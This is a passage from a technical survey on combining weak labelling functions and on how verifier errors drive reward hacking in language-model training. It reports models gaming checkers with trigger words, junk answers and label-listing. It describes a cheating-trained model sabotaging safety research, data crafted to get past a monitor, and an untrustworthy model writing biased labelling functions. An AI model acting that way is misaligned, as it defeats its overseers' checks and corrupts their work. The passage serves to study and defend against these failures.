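3. Estimate how often each verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. This uses the agreement between pairs of verifiers, as in MeTaL, and assumes independent errors.
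4. Calculate the probability that each answer is correct and choose the highest.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
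| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap between choosing the most common answer and always choosing a correct answer when one exists. It also slightly beat o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time, which averaged 86.7% with one answer per question.

Weaver's learned weights account for only part of its gain. With the same verifiers, it beat a plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Dropping verifiers with extreme votes also helped, raising average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. Label models need most functions to be better than chance, and a team can't rewrite a bad reward model the way it would rewrite a bad keyword rule.

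Weaver also needs gold labels for about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate the share of correct answers and to set the thresholds. This is only five to ten questions, but each has 100 answers, so 500 to 1,000 answers are labelled. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training data. Still, the label model works well with the small set. When they instead learned the weights directly from 1% of the labels, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with weights learned from all the labels.

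Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's soft labels. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by at least 97%. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on a new subject.

Weaver performs poorly when correct answers are rare, as on AIMO competition problems. It also depends on verifiers whose scores reflect correctness, and questions of taste have no correct answer for it to estimate. The researchers suggest using its labels to train language models but did not test this.

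### Ranking more than two answers

Datasets such as UltraFeedback contain four answers to each query, which make six pairs. A team could combine the votes on each pair separately, but the results may contradict one another. If three functions rank three of the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

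Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, extend the label model to whole rankings. They measure the difference between two rankings by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. A-B-C-D and B-A-D-C are two apart. If the functions err independently, the probability of their rankings, given the true one, is proportional to

exp(−θ₁d₁ − θ₂d₂ − …),

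where dᵢ is the distance from function i's ranking to the true one and θᵢ is larger for a more accurate function. This is a version of the Mallows model from statistics.

The method estimates the θ values by turning each ranking into pairwise votes and applying a version of the triplet calculation to them. It then chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the functions' rankings, multiplying each distance by that function's θ. When the θ values are equal, this is the Kemeny rule, the equivalent of majority vote for rankings. The result is always a consistent order, though there may be ties.

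Shin and colleagues tested this on lists of five films. They tried to reproduce the order of the films' ratings on the site TMDb, using ratings from other websites as labelling functions. The table gives the end model's average distance from the true ranking (lower is better), apparently rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training labels | Distance |
|---|---|
| Three good functions, Kemeny rule | 0.2273 |
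| Three good functions, label model | 0.2274 |
| Three good and three bad functions, Kemeny rule | 0.2504 |
| Three good and three bad functions, label model | 0.2437 |
| 25% of the gold labels | 0.2465 |
| All the gold labels | 0.2282 |

The label model helped only when the functions differed in quality, and even then leaving out the bad functions worked better. The good functions matched the full set of gold labels, but they used ratings of the same films on another site, which are unusually strong evidence.

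Labelling functions for language-model answers are much less accurate than the method's guarantee for rankings requires. The guarantee requires every function's accuracy parameter θ to be above 4 ln 2, so a function comparing two answers must be right at least 94% of the time. The best function in Hauptvogel and colleagues' tests was right 72% of the time.

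## How label errors change a language model trained on them

A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, that share stays the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own examples by answering queries. A reward model or a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If some kind of wrong answer scores well, the model will write it more often. Through this process, which researchers call reward hacking, wrongly rewarded answers can go from rare to nearly universal.

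The simplest reward is pass or fail, as when a program compares an answer with a known result or runs code against tests. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker acts as a labelling function that gives every answer a label.

### A checker with random errors

Suppose wrong answers pass at rate p and right answers fail at rate q, whatever else they contain. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, a right answer has an expected reward of 1 − q and a wrong one has an expected reward of p. The difference is

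J = (1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q.

Right answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones as long as the fraction of wrong answers that pass and the fraction of right answers that fail add up to less than 1. If 20% of wrong answers pass and 30% of right ones fail, the expected reward is 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a right one, so the difference is half what it would be without label errors.

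Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to one query, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. In an idealised version, the share of wrong answers, w, changes at the rate

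−η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. When Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems and flipped some of the rewards, learning also reversed direction at J = 0.

Real training stops after a limited time, so a delay can still reduce accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the scores from this experiment at J = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right.

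### When the model controls the error rate

Suppose that right answers pass 90% of the time, short wrong ones 10% and long wrong ones 95%. At first, the model's answers are 50% right, 45% short and wrong, and 5% long and wrong. Wrong answers pass 18.5% of the time on average, so J is 1 − 0.185 − 0.1, or about 0.72. Long wrong answers have the highest expected reward, even though the checker looks good by that measure.

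The table shows what happens if each kind of answer becomes more or less common at a rate equal to its expected reward minus the average reward. This is a simplified model of training, and the time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Right | Short and wrong | Long and wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 54% |
| 6 | 88% | under 1% | 12% | 90% |
| 46 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92% |
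| 100 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 95% |

Accuracy rises at first because right answers replace short wrong ones. It peaks around time 6, when nearly all the remaining wrong answers are long and J has fallen to zero. After that, accuracy falls while the pass rate keeps rising. The requirement that p + q be below 1 applies at every moment, but p depends on which wrong answers the model writes, so measuring p only before training isn't enough.

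### Experiments with random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. They flipped some test results during training, then scored the model on 90 other problems using the correct results. They also tried replacing the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass.

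| Source of the training reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups flipped, every answer in the group together | 0.891 |
| 10% of answers flipped separately | 0.864 |
| 10% of test results flipped separately | 0.854 |
| Predictions by a 30-billion-parameter model | 0.871 |
| Predictions by a 4-billion-parameter model | 0.704 |

Flipping every label in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the original, so 10% noise leaves 80% of the signal. Late in training, the average score was within about 2 points of the clean result at 30% group noise but fell substantially at 40%. The margins of error are wide enough that the true drop in score could be 2.9 points even at 20% noise. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so these results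 don't apply to a checker that makes the same mistake every time.

Other models and tasks give less consistent results. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use Qwen. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points from random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. Tolerance measured on Qwen may therefore be a poor guide to other models' tolerance.

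### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on an answer's content. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, so the researchers always knew the right answer. Some checkers passed any answer within 10% of the correct number, and others passed any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives accuracy after training.

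| Checker's errors | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

"Certainly!" and "python" had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model could begin with "Certainly!" and then do the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every answer passed, the rewards within a group were all the same, so accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the models wrote code and then invented its output, and they could no longer do the task. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

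Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers. The harm depended on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases linked to bad answers caused collapse, while rare ones mostly disappeared. A checker's overall error rate predicted the harm poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number made fewer errors at first but did more damage, especially to OLMo.

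Qwen and OLMo did not exploit the error when it was less reliable, with the checker passing wrong "python" answers only half the time. This fits the expected rewards, which were higher for right answers because those always passed.

Models can also learn to avoid being wrongly marked as incorrect. When the checker marked every answer in English as incorrect, Qwen learned to do arithmetic in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

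These triggers were artificial, but models also learn to exploit flaws in real checkers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained on mathematics questions learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long meaningless text, because a specially trained judge model accepted those answers. A rule-based checker stayed stable in the same test. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent wrote increasingly complex code in its actions until the language model judging them accepted bad actions. Adding a style check fixed that problem.

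Rules can also fail if they check only part of the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes logic problems in which models had to find a general rule to explain a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label, so models listed the labels without finding a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of hard problems.

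### Checkers written by a language model

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, built AutoIF, which has a language model write both the instructions and the code that checks whether an answer follows them. It works as follows:

1. The model writes variations on a small set of human-written instructions, such as "Keep your response under 20 characters in length".
2. For each instruction, it writes several checking functions and test cases. AutoIF keeps a function only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions get it right.
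3. The model translates each function back into an instruction. AutoIF discards the pair if this contradicts the original.
4. AutoIF adds the instructions to real user queries, and the model writes several answers to each. The model also rates how well the query, instruction and answer fit together. This removes combinations such as a request for a news article with a two-word limit.
5. Answers that pass more than half of the functions become training examples. AutoIF pairs them with answers that pass none to make preference pairs.

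After training on data from AutoIF, Llama 3 70B followed 90.4% of the instructions in IFEval, a standard test of instructions that code can check. The Qwen team also used AutoIF to train its Qwen2 models.

Steps 2 and 5 are majority votes among functions from one model, so they can't catch a mistake that its functions and test cases all share. Model-written checks can also be too strict. In a study of code repair that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

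OpenAI's rule-based rewards, also from 2024, used a similar idea in safety training. A language model answers narrow questions about each reply, such as whether a refusal contains an apology or judges the user. The method then adds a weighted sum of the answers to the reward model's score. In data programming terms, the questions are prompted labelling functions.

Later work extended this approach to longer lists of criteria, or rubrics. Errors can then come from a judge that misapplies the criteria or from a rubric that leaves out something important, which a better judge doesn't fix. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models on medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share didn't rise, but judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the original model's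 answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### Following the rule without doing the task

Even a correct checking function may cover only part of what the user wants. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like "<<title>>". A function that checks only for the brackets will pass an answer that is just "<<title>>".

Guo and colleagues added a language-model check on whether each answer does what the user meant. They measured the effect with trip wires, which are queries designed to tempt a model into known shortcuts and aren't used in the reward. The model took a shortcut on 7.6% of trip wires, down from 14.5% without the check. *VerIF* (2025) also uses code to check requirements such as length and keywords, and a language model to check those that code can't easily test.

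Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how much quality a model can lose this way. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on requests with added constraints, such as including exactly five numbers. Code checked the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer dealt with the request itself. The table shows averages across five model settings.

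| Training reward | Constraint score (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Constraint checks only | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| Constraint checks with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

The remedy, CALIF, uses the original model from before training to calculate how probable each answer would be if the request had no constraint. An answer that passes a constraint check gets a bonus if it is at least as probable as the original model's answer to the constrained request, but it gets no reward at all if it is more probable than that model's answer to the unconstrained request. The upper limit is necessary because rewarding probability without one taught models to repeat phrases.

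CALIF kept less than half of the improvement on constraints, though some of the improvement it lost probably came from answers with little content. On three other tests that use rubrics, it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for models trained on constraint checks alone.

### Length as a surface cue

Length is one of the easiest features for a model to change. The tests of simple preference rules showed that, in a fixed dataset, length is a weak but useful clue to which answer is better. But a model trained against a reward that favours length can make any answer longer without making it better.

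Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for every 100 words. A language model can then gain as many points by adding 500 words as by correcting a wrong answer, and on hard questions adding words is much easier.

Labels from language models can introduce a bias towards longer answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' preferences. GPT-4 usually agreed with the workers when they preferred the longer answer, but often disagreed when they preferred the shorter one. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the bias may be different in newer models, but the test is still useful.

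A team can run the same test on any set of preference labels by measuring accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is. If the longer answer is better in two pairs out of three, labels that are right on 95% of those pairs and 20% of the others are 70% accurate overall, but a reward model trained on them would learn to strongly favor longer answers.

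Some length errors are harder to exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried checkers that passed any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most cases this only slowed learning, because the models had trouble producing answers of the right length. The damage was greater when the range was close to the natural length of the models' answers. A reward that rises with every extra word is probably easier to exploit, since even a slightly longer answer raises the reward.

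### Why the training record is not enough

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a team cannot detect reward hacking from the training record without some other information about which answers are correct. The record includes the answers, the rewards and the changes in the model. The checker would have given the same rewards whether every answer that passed was right or some were wrong, so training would have produced the same record. Any alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in both cases.

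For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers that pass without also reducing right ones. The proof doesn't cover a person who reads the answers and notices that many of them are just "{", because that person adds information. Moya and colleagues call such checks audits. In their experiments, which included one language model, a correction based on auditing some of the answers reduced wrong answers that passed and increased right ones.

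An audit gives gold labels only for the model's current answers, so a team has to repeat it during training. The team should also record what kind of wrong answers pass. In the example with long and short answers, 17% of passing answers are wrong at the start and about 12% at time 6, so an audit that only counted errors would show an improvement. But long answers make up about half of the errors at the start and nearly all of them at time 6, just before accuracy begins to fall.

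More reliable rewards also help if the team can get them. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on every tenth step fixed most of the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required doing it on every second step.

### When the generator is untrustworthy

The errors described so far are accidental. A language model that writes labelling functions or training data could also introduce errors that serve some other goal, because of its own training or because someone has tampered with it.

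Reward hacking may make a model misaligned beyond the tasks it cheats on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that Anthropic trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers then used the model to help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. A team that trains a model with a faulty checker and then has that model write the next checkers could therefore pass on more than the original error.

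Screening the generator's output may not be enough, because data can pass a screen and still misalign the model trained on it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training data that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by disguising the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play. The test favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also has other defences.

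Removing training examples that look bad can fail to remove an unwanted trait, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a Gemini model had learned from examples written by another model. For two of these traits, blackmail in an artificial test and confusion about dates, they found that having a different model answer a small set of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. They don't yet know which features of the remaining data carry these traits.

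An untrustworthy generator has less influence over a model when it writes labelling functions than when it writes training data, because the functions supply only votes, not the text that the model learns to imitate. But those votes still determine which answers training reinforces. No published experiment seems to have tested how much harm a generator could do through labelling functions alone.

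### What reading the code can reveal

Suppose a language model writes this function to reward answers that give sources:

```python
def gives_source(query, answer):
    text = answer.lower()
    return "according to" in text or "http" in text
```

Anyone who reads the labelling function can see that it never checks whether the source exists, so an invented source will pass. They may also find a special case for one company's name, or a line that sends data elsewhere.

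A labelling function's code doesn't show how often the model will invent sources once it is rewarded for doing so. That depends on how easily the model can produce the trigger and what it does instead of the task, as with "Certainly" and "python". If a function calls another model, reading its code won't reveal most of its behaviour, which depends on that model's weights.

Problems can also come from the set of functions as a whole. One function might reward examples, another detail and a third sources. Each is reasonable, but all three favour longer answers. An untrustworthy generator could exploit this by writing functions that each make sense but all favour the same kind of answer. It could also leave out a function that would catch a particular kind of harm.

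A team can look for such combined effects by running all the functions on pairs of answers that differ in only one way. It might add padding to an answer, insert a fake source or replace one company's name with another's. If the combined reward rises for the padded copy, training will probably make answers longer, even if each function looks harmless on its own. The team will find only the cues it thinks to test, so it also needs to audit what the model writes during training.
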